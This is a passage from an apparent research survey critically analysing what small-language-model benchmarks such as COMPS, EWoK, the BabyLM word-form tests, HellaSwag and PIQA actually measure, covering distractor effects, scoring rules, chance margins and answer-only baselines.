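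For each property, they took up to ten concepts that have it and paired each one with four that lack it. Three of the four resemble the correct concept. For the property of having stripes, a zebra is paired with a horse (close to the zebra in a hierarchy of categories), a deer (shares many properties with it), a giraffe (has a name that occurs in similar texts) and a bat (picked at random). This gave 49,280 base pairs.

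Three harder parts build on the 13,888 base pairs about animals. One introduces a made-up word. The other two also add a distractor, a second made-up word for the animal that lacks the property. An early distractor comes before the relevant sentence, and a late distractor comes after it, just before the conclusion. The table shows one item in all four parts, with the log-probabilities that GPT-J, a causal model with 6 billion parameters, gave to "has hooves". Every conclusion about a made-up word begins with "Therefore".

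| Part | Introduction | Conclusion | Correct version | Wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | a horse (wrong: a dog) has hooves | −3.83 | −4.96 |
| Made-up word | A fep is a horse (wrong: a dog). | a fep has hooves | −2.15 | −3.39 |
| Early distractor | A wug is a dog. A fep is a horse. | a fep (wrong: a wug) has hooves | −2.92 | −2.90 |
| Late distractor | A fep is a horse. A wug is a dog. | a fep (wrong: a wug) has hooves | −3.62 | −3.09 |

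GPT-J gets the first two right, narrowly fails with the early distractor and clearly fails with the late one. The scores cover only the property phrase, given the words before it. Holtzman and colleagues had used this method for causes and effects.

### What distractors did to accuracy

Misra and colleagues tested 22 models with 11 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on at least 2 billion tokens. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent throughout.

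| Part | Pairs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base, all concepts | 49,280 | 68.4 |
| Base, animals only | 13,888 | 67.1 |
| Made-up word | 13,888 | 68.9 |
| Early distractor | 13,888 | 59.2 |
| Late distractor | 13,888 | 47.2 |

Accuracy on base pairs depended heavily on how similar the wrong concept was to the right one. Models did well when the two were unrelated, such as when deciding whether a bear or a bottle can breathe, and much worse when they were similar, such as a walrus and a shark. GPT-J reached only 76 per cent on similar concepts, and it chose correctly against all four wrong concepts for only 53 per cent of combinations of property and concept (guessing would give 6.25 per cent). Much of the knowledge behind a good base score may therefore be coarse, such as the difference between animals and containers.

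Made-up words did not lower the models' accuracy, but this does not show that the models managed inheritance. When they got a base pair wrong, they were still right on the matching made-up-word pair 41.3 per cent of the time. In such cases, a model gives "can fly" a higher probability after "A penguin" than after "A robin", yet gives it a higher probability for a wug that is a robin than for a wug that is a penguin. The model cannot have based the second answer on inheritance, because it did not connect the property with robins.

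The distractors lowered accuracy by 9.7 points when they came early and 21.7 points when they came late. Position mattered most for the causal models, and late distractors lowered the accuracy of the larger ones more. On items whose base pair it had answered correctly, GPT-J's accuracy with late distractors was about 24 per cent, which is 26.2 points below chance. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 also scored below chance on a sample of these items. The large causal models evidently tended to attach the property to whichever name had come last. Masked models lost accuracy too, but position had no consistent effect on them.

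Misra and colleagues checked whether the results depended on their choice of words. Models made the same choice 80 per cent of the time with newly generated nonsense words, and 90 per cent of the time with "is a type of" instead of "is". The researchers did not test people on the distractors. People might also occasionally make mistakes on sentences about feps and wugs, so 100 per cent is a logical standard, not a measured human one.

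### What the BabyLM score on COMPS combines

BabyLM reports a single COMPS score, which appears to be a plain average of the four parts, since the changes Bylinina gives for the parts (discussed below) average to the change she gives for the whole. If so, half of the score comes from items with distractors. The next table shows what four idealised strategies would score. The associating model always links the property with the right animal but ignores which made-up word belongs to that animal.

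| Strategy | Base | Made-up word | Early distractor | Late distractor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Choosing the last name introduced | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Perfect association only | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Knowledge and inheritance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A model could thus reach 75 without inheriting anything, and no small model comes close. The official GPT-2 baselines score 51.8 after training on 10 million words and 55.9 after 100 million. Averaging the results of Misra and colleagues in the same way gives 60.9 for their 22 models, so the 100-million-word baseline is about halfway between guessing and models trained on at least 15 times as much text. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on conversations between children and caregivers,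 and it scored 51.6 after 10 million words.

With about 91,000 pairs, random guessing would score within roughly 0.4 points of 50 if the pairs were independent. The real range is wider because many pairs share a property or an animal. A score of 51.8 still probably reflects some learning, but very little.

BabyLM may also have changed the scoring. Charpentier and colleagues describe its version as comparing the probabilities of two sentences. If those probabilities include the concept's name, a model can score higher because it assigns "dog" a higher probability than "walrus". Scoring only the property phrase avoids this effect.

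### Starting words from images

If COMPS measures knowledge of objects, a model given extra information about objects should score higher. Bylinina could test this with her small masked models. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding, which normally starts out random and changes during training. Bylinina instead used images to set the starting embeddings of words that label parts of pictures.

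For each such word, she collected the picture regions that people had labelled with it, from four datasets with 563,000 labelled regions. A vision model turned each region into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists became the word's starting embedding. The vision models had learned from images without any text, so they added no words to the training budget. Only about 10 per cent of the different words in the corpus had a picture label, but these words make up 85 per cent of the running text.

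She tested three vision models at three vocabulary sizes and compared each of the nine configurations with a text-only model of the same vocabulary size.

| Part of COMPS | Average change in points | Configurations that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Base | +1.37 | 9 of 9 |
| Made-up word | +3.65 | 9 of 9 |
| Early distractor | +0.15 | 4 of 9 |
| Late distractor | +0.04 | 4 of 9 |
| Whole test | +1.30 | 9 of 9 |

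The nine comparisons are not independent, because every three configurations share one text-only baseline, so the probability of nine gains by chance can't simply be taken as 1 in 512, as it would be for nine fair coin flips. A repetition with three random starting points provides useful further evidence. The COMPS gain was positive each time (1.46, 1.05 and 0.77 points), while every other zero-shot score rose in some runs and fell in others.

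Bylinina used her frequency-labelled test of object knowledge, adapted from an existing test called VP-Swap, to find out which words accounted for the effect. The test's 7,416 items cover colour, material, size and shape. The models that started from images scored 2.2 to 2.9 points higher than the text-only ones in all three runs, a clearer advantage than on COMPS.

But Bylinina could not trace the gain to the words with image-based starts. Noun pairs in which both words had one gained about 3 points and the other pairs about 1 point, though the two groups also differed in word frequency. In the two highest frequency bands, both nouns had an image-based start in 726 pairs, and at least one lacked it in only 3. When she reweighted the groups to the same mix of frequencies, the gains were 1.2 and 1.0 points. Moreover, 76 per cent of the nouns counted as having no image-based start contained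 fragments that did have one, so the comparison group was also partly based on images.

She tried to separate the effect of images from that of word frequency by generating pictures for 1,155 rarer words. These words should have improved if images caused the gain, but they did not, and overall accuracy changed by +0.5, 0.0 and −1.0 points in three runs. However, the test had little chance of detecting such an effect. The generated scenes showed several target words at once in much the same style, so the new embeddings were very similar. Their average similarity was 0.71, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.002 for embeddings from real pictures.

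In these results, COMPS was the only zero-shot test in BabyLM's suite that responded consistently to a change that should affect knowledge of objects, and it responded in the expected parts. A model's score on the base pairs therefore reflects more than its general command of English.

Bylinina's results are much weaker evidence that COMPS measures knowledge of properties rather than associations. Bylinina takes the gain to mean that initializing word embeddings from images helps a model know that a banana is yellow. The gain could equally come from a stronger link between the two words. If people label overlapping parts of a picture "yellow" and "banana", the two embeddings start out alike, and a model may assign one word a higher probability near the other. Stronger association would raise accuracy on base pairs and made-up words but not on distractor items, where both versions contain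 the same animals, and this is the pattern she found.

The single COMPS score also hides most of the differences between its four parts. A change of 3.65 points in one part and almost none in two others appeared as an overall change of only 1.3 points. Reporting the four parts separately would show whether a gain involves anything beyond association. Counting how often each concept occurs in the training text would also help, because a higher base score may only mean that a model has learned more about words that are common in that text.

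### Two tests of made-up word forms

Made-up words can also test whether a model extends patterns of word formation, which requires no knowledge of what the words mean. BabyLM added two such tests in 2025. One comes from *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* by Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023), who changed one or two letters in 50 irregular English verbs to make new ones, such as "veed", and asked 28 volunteers for the past tense. The regular form ("veeded") was always the most common answer, but some wrote "ved" or "vode".

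The other test, from *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024), covers how English adjectives become nouns by adding "-ity" (available, availability) or "-ness" (selfish, selfishness). The researchers generated 200 adjectives, 50 for each of four endings, and 22 native speakers chose the better noun for each. Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", so "friquish" becomes "friquishness". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary, and "cormasive" could become "cormasivity" or "cormasiveness".

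For both tests, BabyLM correlates the model's probability for each form with the share of people who preferred it. Charpentier and colleagues do not specify the type of correlation. The usual one, Pearson's, is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $x_i$ is the model's value for form $i$, $y_i$ is the human share, and the bars mark averages. It runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0 means that the model's values give no help in predicting people's preferences, and a negative value means that the model tends to favour the forms that people like less.

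With few items, neither result is very informative. For $n$ unrelated pairs of values, $r$ typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. That is 0.14 for 50 verbs, so a model with no relevant knowledge would score between about −0.28 and 0.28 in 95 per cent of cases. For 200 adjectives, the range is about −0.14 to 0.14. Padovani and colleagues report past-tense scores between −0.01 and −0.19 for their model and its variants, all of which are consistent with a true correlation of zero.

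A model can also get a low score while picking the right forms. Unless the code first converts the probabilities into shares for each word, they depend heavily on how odd the invented stem looks, which is unrelated to the choice of ending. The past-tense score can even fall below zero, because summing log-probabilities favours short strings and "ved" is shorter than "veeded".

High scores on the adjective test need the same caution, because a model can score very well by learning two regular endings. Suppose that speakers always choose "-ity" after "-able" and "-ness" after "-ish", and that for each of the two variable endings they split evenly on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between words. A rule that looks only at the ending and predicts "-ity" 100, 0, 50 and 50 per cent of the time would then correlate with the speakers' choices at about 0.89.

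The adjective test is also noisy. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) reports an average of 66.9 for ten training runs of a 100-million-parameter model, presumably a correlation of 0.67 multiplied by 100. The standard error was 2.47, about nine times BLiMP's. The average is probably too high, because it uses the best saved version of each model for each test, which favours lucky results when a test is noisy. One version chosen for its overall performance scored 57.5.

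Padovani and colleagues probably compared adjective scores on two different scales. They call their own scores of up to 0.55 near zero and far below the baseline's 38.5, which is likely 0.385 multiplied by 100. If so, their best variant beat the baseline.

Changes in scores during training do not settle what the tests measure. Charpentier and colleagues found that past-tense scores stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words and then rose. They suggest that the models may have moved from memorising or overgeneralising to true generalisation. Adjective scores were not strongly related to the amount of training text, though one would expect some improvement if the adjective test measured a skill that models learn from more English text.

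Larger models are not reliably closer to people either. GPT-J agreed with the majority of speakers on 63 per cent of the "-ive" adjectives and 50 per cent of the "-ous" ones, while the much stronger GPT-4 agreed on 44 and 40 per cent. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to how models count words. People seem to generalise from how many different words follow a pattern, whereas GPT-J gives more weight to frequent words. Most similar adjectives take "-ity", but GPT-J turned the made-up "pepulative" into "pepulativeness", probably because "manipulativeness" is far more common in its training text than "manipulativity".

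They also argue that GPT-J works by analogy with stored words rather than by rules. They fitted a rule-based and an analogy-based model to its training text and compared their predictions with GPT-J's choices. The analogy-based model did better on "-ous", but on "-ive" its advantage over the best rule-based version was not statistically significant. GPT-J's confidence is better evidence. A pure rule would treat frequent and rare nouns alike, but GPT-J was more confident about nouns it had seen more than 100 times than about those it had seen at most 10 times, even after endings like "-ish" that have almost no exceptions.

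If small models work in the same way, a few common nouns in a 10-million-word corpus could determine how they treat invented adjectives. Their scores would then depend as much on the choice of corpus as on their ability to form new words. The 2026 test suite that Meyer lists keeps COMPS but includes neither of the two word-form tests.

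## World knowledge used in context

COMPS tests knowledge of properties that a thing has in any situation, such as a horse's hooves. Other everyday knowledge depends on the situation. Whether a piano is on someone's left depends on which way that person is facing, so a model can't learn the answer in advance from text about pianos. BabyLM tests this kind of knowledge with EWoK, and BabyLM models score close to chance on it.

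### Facts, plausibility and fit

Recalling a fact means giving a high probability to a true statement such as "Paris is the capital of France", which may have appeared word for word in the training data. Judging whether a sentence is plausible on its own means, for example, preferring a fox chasing a rabbit to a rabbit chasing a fox. Memory may be enough here too, because text about foxes chasing rabbits is more common. Judging whether a sentence fits a situation depends on the context. "The glass is empty" is as ordinary as "The glass is full", so only a description of what happened to the glass can favour one over the other.

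*Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) tested separately whether models prefer plausible sentences and whether an implausible sentence becomes more probable after a context that makes sense of it. On the first test, every model gave every plausible sentence a higher probability than its slightly altered, implausible version. To give an invented example of the second, "The teapot scolded the spoon" should become more probable after an introduction to a talking teapot. Results on this test varied by model and by type of context, and introducing an unusual protagonist helped more often than describing an unrealistic scenario. Even a success is ambiguous, because a context that mentions a teapot makes the word "teapot" more probable whether or not the story makes sense.

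### How an EWoK item works

EWoK avoids this problem by crossing two contexts with two target sentences. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, illustrate the design with a piano that stands in front of Ali. In context $C_1$ Ali turns left, and in $C_2$ Ali turns right. Target $T_1$ places the piano to the right of Ali, and $T_2$ places it to the left. A left turn puts the piano on Ali's right, so $T_1$ belongs with $C_1$ and $T_2$ with $C_2$. The model has to satisfy two inequalities:

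$$P(T_1\mid C_1)>P(T_1\mid C_2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(T_2\mid C_2)>P(T_2\mid C_1)$$

Each inequality compares the probability of the same sentence after two different contexts. If "right" is a more common word than "left", this raises the probability of $T_1$ equally on both sides of the first inequality, so the target's own probability can't determine the answer.

An item earns one point if both inequalities hold and half a point if only one does. The table shows how three imaginary models score on the piano item. The first four columns of numbers are log-probabilities, and the last two are the points under EWoK's rule and under an alternative that compares the two targets after the same context.

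| Model | $T_1$ after $C_1$ | $T_1$ after $C_2$ | $T_2$ after $C_1$ | $T_2$ after $C_2$ | EWoK's rule | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by the context | −8.0 | −8.0 | −8.4 | −8.4 | 0.5 (two ties) | 0.5 |
| Gives any target a higher probability after "left" | −8.0 | −8.5 | −8.4 | −8.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slightly sensitive to the right link | −8.0 | −8.3 | −8.9 | −8.6 | 1 | 0.5 |

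The second model reacts to the context, but in the same way for both targets, so it gets one inequality right and the other wrong. The first model satisfies neither inequality, because its probabilities are tied. Ivanova and colleagues say that a system whose responses do not depend on the context should score 50 per cent, and for ratings they give half credit for a tie. When models rated each combination of context and target from 1 to 5 and ties earned no credit, MPT-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 2 per cent because it gave nearly every combination the same rating.

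The third model's probabilities shift by 0.3 in the right direction for both targets, so it gets full marks under EWoK's rule. It loses half a point under the alternative because it favors $T_1$ by 0.6 on average, and the context shifts its probabilities too little to reverse this. The alternative is therefore stricter on models that link context and target correctly but weakly, as one would expect a small model to do.

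The researchers generated the items from 880 templates with gaps for people, objects and places. They filled the templates in five ways to produce five versions of the test, with 4,374 items in total. The templates cover 11 domains of knowledge that psychologists have studied, such as social relations and the behaviour of materials. Some contexts state the concept almost directly, while others require the model to infer it, as when one person pays another a salary and the target identifies the boss.

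### People and larger models

Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, 1,262 people in the United States rated how much sense a context and target made together. Each person saw only one of the four combinations in an item, so nobody could work out the answer by comparing them. (The study's abstract gives a total of 12,480 human measurements. That must count something other than single ratings, since participants saw 57 items each on average.)

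People scored 95.1 per cent and the best model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 80.1. The largest model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, scored 77.5, only 2.9 points more than the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 65.5. These models date from 2019 to early 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to today's strongest systems, but they are useful for judging small ones. Nearly every model scored lower when tested by prompting than by comparing probabilities.

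The table shows six of the 11 domains, in per cent correct.

| Domain | Example of the contrast | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | polite or rude; respecting or insulting | 85.9 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Material dynamics | cloth or liquid; foldable or pourable | 81.6 | 88.5 | 91.1 |
| Physical dynamics | a speck on a ball turns or doesn't; the ball rolls or slides | 70.6 | 92.0 | 83.3 |
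| Agent properties | likes one thing less than another; which one they prefer | 68.3 | 77.8 | 97.5 |
| Physical relations | takes up more space; which object is bigger | 62.7 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Spatial relations | left or right of something | 61.5 | 74.9 | 95.8 |

Social interactions were easiest for both models and people. Spatial relations were hardest for the models but easy for people, who still made some mistakes. Many accepted that a bakery north of someone would be south of them once that person turned around, which confuses compass directions with left and right. Some labels were also doubtful. One item treated a cooler inside a car as invisible from outside, although cars have windows. The human score is therefore an imperfect measure of what people know.

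The models' scores changed with the names and objects used, although these should not affect the answer. Across the five versions, Microsoft's phi-1.5 scored between 68.6 and 75.6 per cent, while people scored between 94.2 and 95.7. A seven-point difference between two models could therefore come from the names and objects if the models were tested on different versions.

### Cues that the crossed design leaves in

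The design prevents a model from scoring well by favouring the more probable target, but a model can still benefit from associations between words in the context and words in the target. For example, "polite" tends to occur with "respecting" and "rude" with "insulting" in large text corpora, and a model can use this without representing the scene. To measure how well such associations alone can score, Ivanova and colleagues built a baseline from word2vec, an older method that computes a word's embedding from the words around it. The baseline ignores word order. It adds up the word embeddings in each context and in the target, then chooses the context whose total is more similar to the target's.

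The baseline's results correlated strongly with the models' accuracy across domains and versions, but not with people's. This suggests that the models did better on items where word association pointed to the answer. The baseline itself scored low, at 39 per cent (well below chance) in the 2024 version of the study and 54.2 per cent in the published 2025 version. Ties probably explain the difference. In many items the two contexts contain the same words in a different order ("Ann pays Bo" and "Bo pays Ann"), so the baseline rates them equally. If ties got no credit in the first version and half credit in the second, about 30 per cent of the baseline's comparisons would have to be ties, which is plausible for a test with so many swapped names.

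In the piano item, the correct target for the context with "left" contains "right", so a model that raises the probability of a word it has just processed will get both inequalities wrong and score zero. Language models commonly repeat words this way, which may partly explain why spatial relations were so hard for them.

Models did worse on longer items. Unexpectedly, they also did worse on items with more common words, because the two hardest domains, physical and spatial relations, have the most common words. After controlling for domain, common words helped slightly. A one-standard-deviation increase in word frequency raised the odds of a correct answer by about 7 per cent, and a one-standard-deviation increase in length lowered them by about 4 per cent. For a model that is right 70 per cent of the time, those are changes of about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points, far smaller than the differences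 between domains.

Ivanova and colleagues conclude that a domain's subject matter affects accuracy even after accounting for these features. Their analysis only partly supports this because it left out the word2vec baseline, so the differences between domains may still reflect how much word association helps in each.

### Scores of small models

In Charpentier and colleagues' report on the 2025 BabyLM Challenge, EWoK scores stay between roughly 47 and 58 per cent throughout training. Most other results are closer to 50. *Mask and You Shall Receive* (Edman and Fraser, 2025) describes a training method for masked models that more often hides the words the model predicts least well. The paper compares this method with ordinary masking in eight set-ups. The table shows the range of scores across those set-ups, alongside results for other small models and GPT-2 XL.

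| Models | Training text | EWoK score |
|---|---|---|
| Edman and Fraser, eight set-ups | 10 million words | 49.0 to 51.2 |
| Padovani and colleagues, dialogue model and six variants | 10 million words | 49.6 to 50.8 |
| Official GPT-2 baseline | 10 million words | 50.6 |
| Official GPT-2 baseline | 100 million words | 54.4 |
| Wasserman and Beauchemin, six French models | about 93 million words | 50.5 to 52.3 |
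| Velasco and Roque, models with 28 million parameters | up to 2 billion tokens | 52.7 to 52.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | about 8 billion tokens | 65.5 |

Whether such differences are meaningful depends on the number of items. On a test with $n$ independent two-way items, 95 per cent of random guessers score within $98/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points of 50 per cent, and two models' scores must differ by about $139/\sqrt{n}$ points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. With 2,200 items, half as many as the templates can produce, random guessers fall within 2.1 points of 50 per cent, as Wasserman and Beauchemin calculated, and two models must differ by 3.0 points.

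The official baseline's improvement from 50.6 to 54.4 passes this test, so ten times as much text probably helped. None of the differences within the first two rows passes. The true margins are probably wider, because items made from the same template are similar. If a model always got all five versions of a template right or all five wrong, the 2,200 items would be equivalent to only 440 independent ones. The margin would then be 4.7 points and the required difference 6.6, and even the 100-million-word baseline's score would be within the range of guessing.

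The same calculation explains much of the spread in the 2025 training curves. Teams could score partly trained models on a fifth of the items, also 440, so scores from 45 to 55 would be unsurprising. The curves generally rise during training, which is better evidence of learning than any single score.

Wasserman and Beauchemin's experiments show how easily chance variation can be mistaken for improvement. When they replaced 38 million words of their corpus with Wikipedia text chosen to suit EWoK, the score rose from 51.59 to 52.32, just above the range expected from guessing. But shuffling the sentences of an otherwise identical corpus had changed the score by 0.64 points, nearly as much. Another model, trained with the same amount of targeted text as well as instruction data and a different tokenizer, scored 50.59. If all six models were guessing, the chance that at least one would score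 above 52.1, the top of the guessing range, is about 14 per cent.

They also gave the model vocabulary lists and retrieved passages, but this didn't help, and they conclude that no suitable test of world knowledge exists for models of this size. Their results can't support so broad a claim, because the model knew only French and the test items were in English.

The largest reported gain came from changing the tokenizer. According to Charpentier and colleagues, a 2025 entry by Bölücü and Can improved by about 20 per cent on EWoK when its tokenizer split words into meaningful parts, such as "un" and "happy". If the starting score was 50, the new score would be 60 if the gain is relative and 70 if it is in percentage points. Either score would be far above those of the other small models and worth replicating, unless the starting score was unusually low.

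### How BabyLM scores the items

BabyLM's scoring rule for EWoK could explain some of these results. Charpentier and colleagues describe it only in passing, saying that their entity-tracking test, like EWoK, checks whether a model gives the correct continuation the highest probability. This sounds more like comparing two targets after one context than one target after two contexts. If so, the official scores follow the stricter alternative in the worked example, and weak but correct links between context and target could earn no credit. BabyLM scores would then not be comparable with those of Ivanova and colleagues, including the 65.5 for GPT-2 XL.

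Păpușoi and Nisioi showed on BLiMP that the 2024 and 2025 code counts a tie as correct. They did not test EWoK, but the effect there could be large. Under EWoK's own rule, a model unaffected by the context would tie on every comparison and so score 100. A model that predicts each word only from the one before it would come close, because both contexts usually end with a full stop and the target is the same. Under the alternative rule, a model that depends only on word frequency would tie wherever the two targets contain the same words in a different order.

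Edman and Fraser found a result that fits this explanation. They accidentally trained one model with too small a batch size for its learning rate, and its prediction error rose sharply and never recovered. As expected, the model did badly on BLiMP and the fine-tuned tasks, but it did remarkably well on EWoK and COMPS. Such a model may give much the same probabilities whatever the context, which would produce ties. Edman and Fraser did not check for ties, so the cause remains uncertain. The result led them to question whether BabyLM's metrics can be trusted, and that doubt is justified for EWoK until the score is explained.

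### What a score near 50 can mean

A small model could score 50 because it does not use context, but other evidence makes this unlikely as a general explanation. Padovani and colleagues gave their dialogue model a caregiver's remark and two replies of equal length, the child's real reply and a random one from another conversation. The model preferred the real reply 64.3 per cent of the time. Further training on such pairs raised this to 68.4 per cent, while the EWoK score stayed at 50.1. The model evidently uses the previous sentence to predict the next one. However, a reply can fit a remark because it shares the topic or is the kind of answer a question calls for, and a model can learn either pattern without knowing that a piano's position relative to someone changes when they turn.

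Missing knowledge is another possibility, starting with vocabulary. A model that has never seen the word "transparent" can't know that it describes things one can see through. *Baby Scale* (2026), a study of models trained on the speech that individual children heard, avoids this problem by keeping only the test items whose every token occurs at least once in the training text. The filter makes the test fairer, but it leaves fewer items, so guessing can produce a wider range of scores, and studies with different training texts use different versions of EWoK. One occurrence of a word is also a very low requirement, because small models handle the meanings of rare words poorly in LongTail-Swap.

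EWoK may also be too hard to distinguish between models of this size. Velasco and Roque's 28-million-parameter models learned from at least 13 times as much text as a Strict model can, and still scored below 53. Doubling the size to 58 million parameters hardly changed the scores, though larger models scored higher. Phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that Microsoft trained mainly on computer code, scored 52.2. Its successor phi-1.5, with the same number of parameters but more varied training text, scored 72.7. EWoK scores seem to depend on the kind of training text as well as its amount, and BabyLM models have little room to differ by more than the test's margin of error.

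An overall score of 50 can also be the average of opposite results in different domains. A model that relies on word association might score 60 on social interactions and 40 on spatial relations, where repeating "left" leads to the wrong answer. Reporting the domains separately would show this, although some have too few items to support strong conclusions. The spatial relations domain has only 245 items, while agent properties make up more than a quarter of the full set and so strongly influence the overall score.

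Running the test with the contexts deleted would settle some of these doubts. A model would then have nothing to match the targets with, so the code should report 50. A higher score would mean that the scoring rewards something other than knowledge used in context.

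## Commonsense tests and what their answer options give away

Commonsense tests supply far less of the information needed to choose an answer than EWoK, where the context contains the facts that decide between the two targets. The model has to fill in the rest from commonsense, which *Global PIQA* defines as the physical, social and world knowledge that most people in a community share. Small open models score well above chance on several commonsense tests, but much of that score can come from the way the answers are written.

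### Knowledge that writers leave out

People seldom write down what their readers already know, so a writer is more likely to mention that a pencil is blue than that it is yellow. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurred four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time".

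Models inherit reporting bias from their training text. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colours that models predict for objects with the colours mentioned in text, and found that the models did worse on objects with a stronger reporting bias. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), models recognise impossible events more easily than unusual ones. Almost nobody writes about impossible events, so models give them low probabilities. People often write about unusual events, so models have trouble telling them from ordinary ones. A commonsense test is therefore easier for models if its wrong answers describe impossible things.

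Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, report that earlier studies repeatedly found models of about GPT-2's size exaggerating reporting bias. Their own tests on the typical colours of objects suggest that very large models can overcome some of it. The models may do so by using indirect evidence. For example, Gordon and Van Durme point out that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break, although the sentence reports an exception.

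### How HellaSwag got its wrong endings

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) contains 70,000 questions in which a model chooses the best of four endings for a short description. The descriptions come from video captions and from articles on the how-to site WikiHow, and the right ending is the text that came next in the source. One item, labelled "Shaving", begins with a bearded man who talks to the camera and makes faces. In the right ending he "holds up a razor and begins shaving his face". In one wrong ending he eats on a ladder while still talking.

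HellaSwag replaced an earlier benchmark, SWAG, which BERT had nearly solved within months. To find out why, Zellers and colleagues trained and tested BERT on SWAG's endings without the descriptions. Its accuracy fell only from 86.7 to 74.8 per cent, where chance is 25. An older, weaker language model had written the wrong endings, and BERT had learned to recognise its style.

For HellaSwag they used a better writer, OpenAI's first GPT model, and a procedure called adversarial filtering:

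1. GPT writes many wrong endings for each description.
2. BERT trains on a random 80 per cent of the questions to tell the real endings from GPT's.
3. In the other 20 per cent, the procedure replaces the wrong endings that BERT spots easily with harder ones.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with new random splits until BERT's accuracy stops falling.
5. Crowd workers then look for wrong endings that seem realistic, and the researchers replace those too.

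The majority vote of five people picked the right ending 95.6 per cent of the time, while fine-tuned BERT picked it 47.3 per cent of the time. Zellers and colleagues extrapolated that, without better methods, a model would need more than 100,000 years of training on one graphics processor to match people.

Epoch AI, on its *HellaSwag* page, describes the benchmark as resistant by construction to the shallow strategies of earlier models. This protection holds for models up to BERT's level but is weaker against stronger ones. When Zellers and colleagues filtered some WikiHow questions with a smaller version of BERT, the larger version scored 63 per cent on them.

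### PIQA, WinoGrande and ARC

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) tests knowledge of how to do things with everyday objects. Each item gives a goal and two proposed methods, only one of which works. In one item, the goal is to find something lost on the carpet, and the options are to cover the end of a vacuum cleaner with a hair net, which works, or with a solid seal, which doesn't.

Bisk and colleagues ran into reporting bias even while collecting items. When they asked people to think of tasks and tools without any prompt, most thought of forks, knives, hammers and drills. The researchers then showed each writer a craft project from the website Instructables as inspiration, and asked for a goal, a solution and a similar solution that would fail. In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two solutions differ by only one or two words. People wrote both solutions, so a model can't succeed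 by spotting machine-written text. The right and wrong solutions also have almost the same distribution of lengths. The majority vote of human judges was correct 94.9 per cent of the time. The best model of the time, RoBERTa with 355 million parameters, reached 77.1 per cent after fine-tuning, and the original GPT, with 124 million, reached 69.2.

WinoGrande balances its answers more strictly. As *GPT-Neo for commonsense reasoning* (2022) explains, its questions come in pairs that differ by one word, which reverses the answer. If a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because one of them is too large, the answer is the trophy, but if one of them is too small, the answer is the suitcase. A model that always prefers "trophy" gets one question right and the other wrong. Reporting bias should matter less for ARC's science questions because textbooks state many of the facts they require.

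Doubts about what commonsense tests measure predate HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) examined whether high scores on SWAG and the Winograd Schema Challenge, the pronoun test that WinoGrande builds on, show that a system has common sense.

### Scoring the answers alone

An answer-only baseline is a model's score when it sees the answer options without the question, as in Holtzman and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules. If the model still picks the right ending, its score reflects how the wrong endings were written. Another PIQA item, for example, asks how to make an outdoor pillow and offers two solutions: blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band, or do the same with a tin can. A model could reject the tin can without reading about the pillow, because blowing into a can and tying it up is odd whatever the goal.

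Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, ran this check on HellaSwag's 10,042 validation questions, which researchers commonly use as the test set. They scored each ending by its mean log-probability, first with the full question and then without it. The table gives the results as percentages. The answer-only scores are sums of rounded shares, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Parameters | With question | Answers only | Same choice both times |
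|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 1 billion | 41 | 34 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 1.5 billion | 42 | 32 | 65 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 45 | 37 | 71 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 59 | 44 | 70 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 62 | 47 | 69 |
| Granite 3.1 | 1 billion | 62 | 47 | 72 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 66 | 48 | 69 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 69 | 52 | 71 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 84 | 62 | 71 |
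| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 87 | 65 | 74 |

Every model beat the chance level of 25% even when the question was removed. Llama 3.2 scored 37 points above chance with the question and 22 without it, so the endings alone can account for more than half of its margin above chance. Replacing the question with the filler text "Lorem ipsum dolor" gave much the same result as removing it. The models are unlikely to have simply memorised the answers, because many of the endings they chose both with and without the question were wrong. Llama 3.2 chose the same wrong ending both times on a quarter of the questions.

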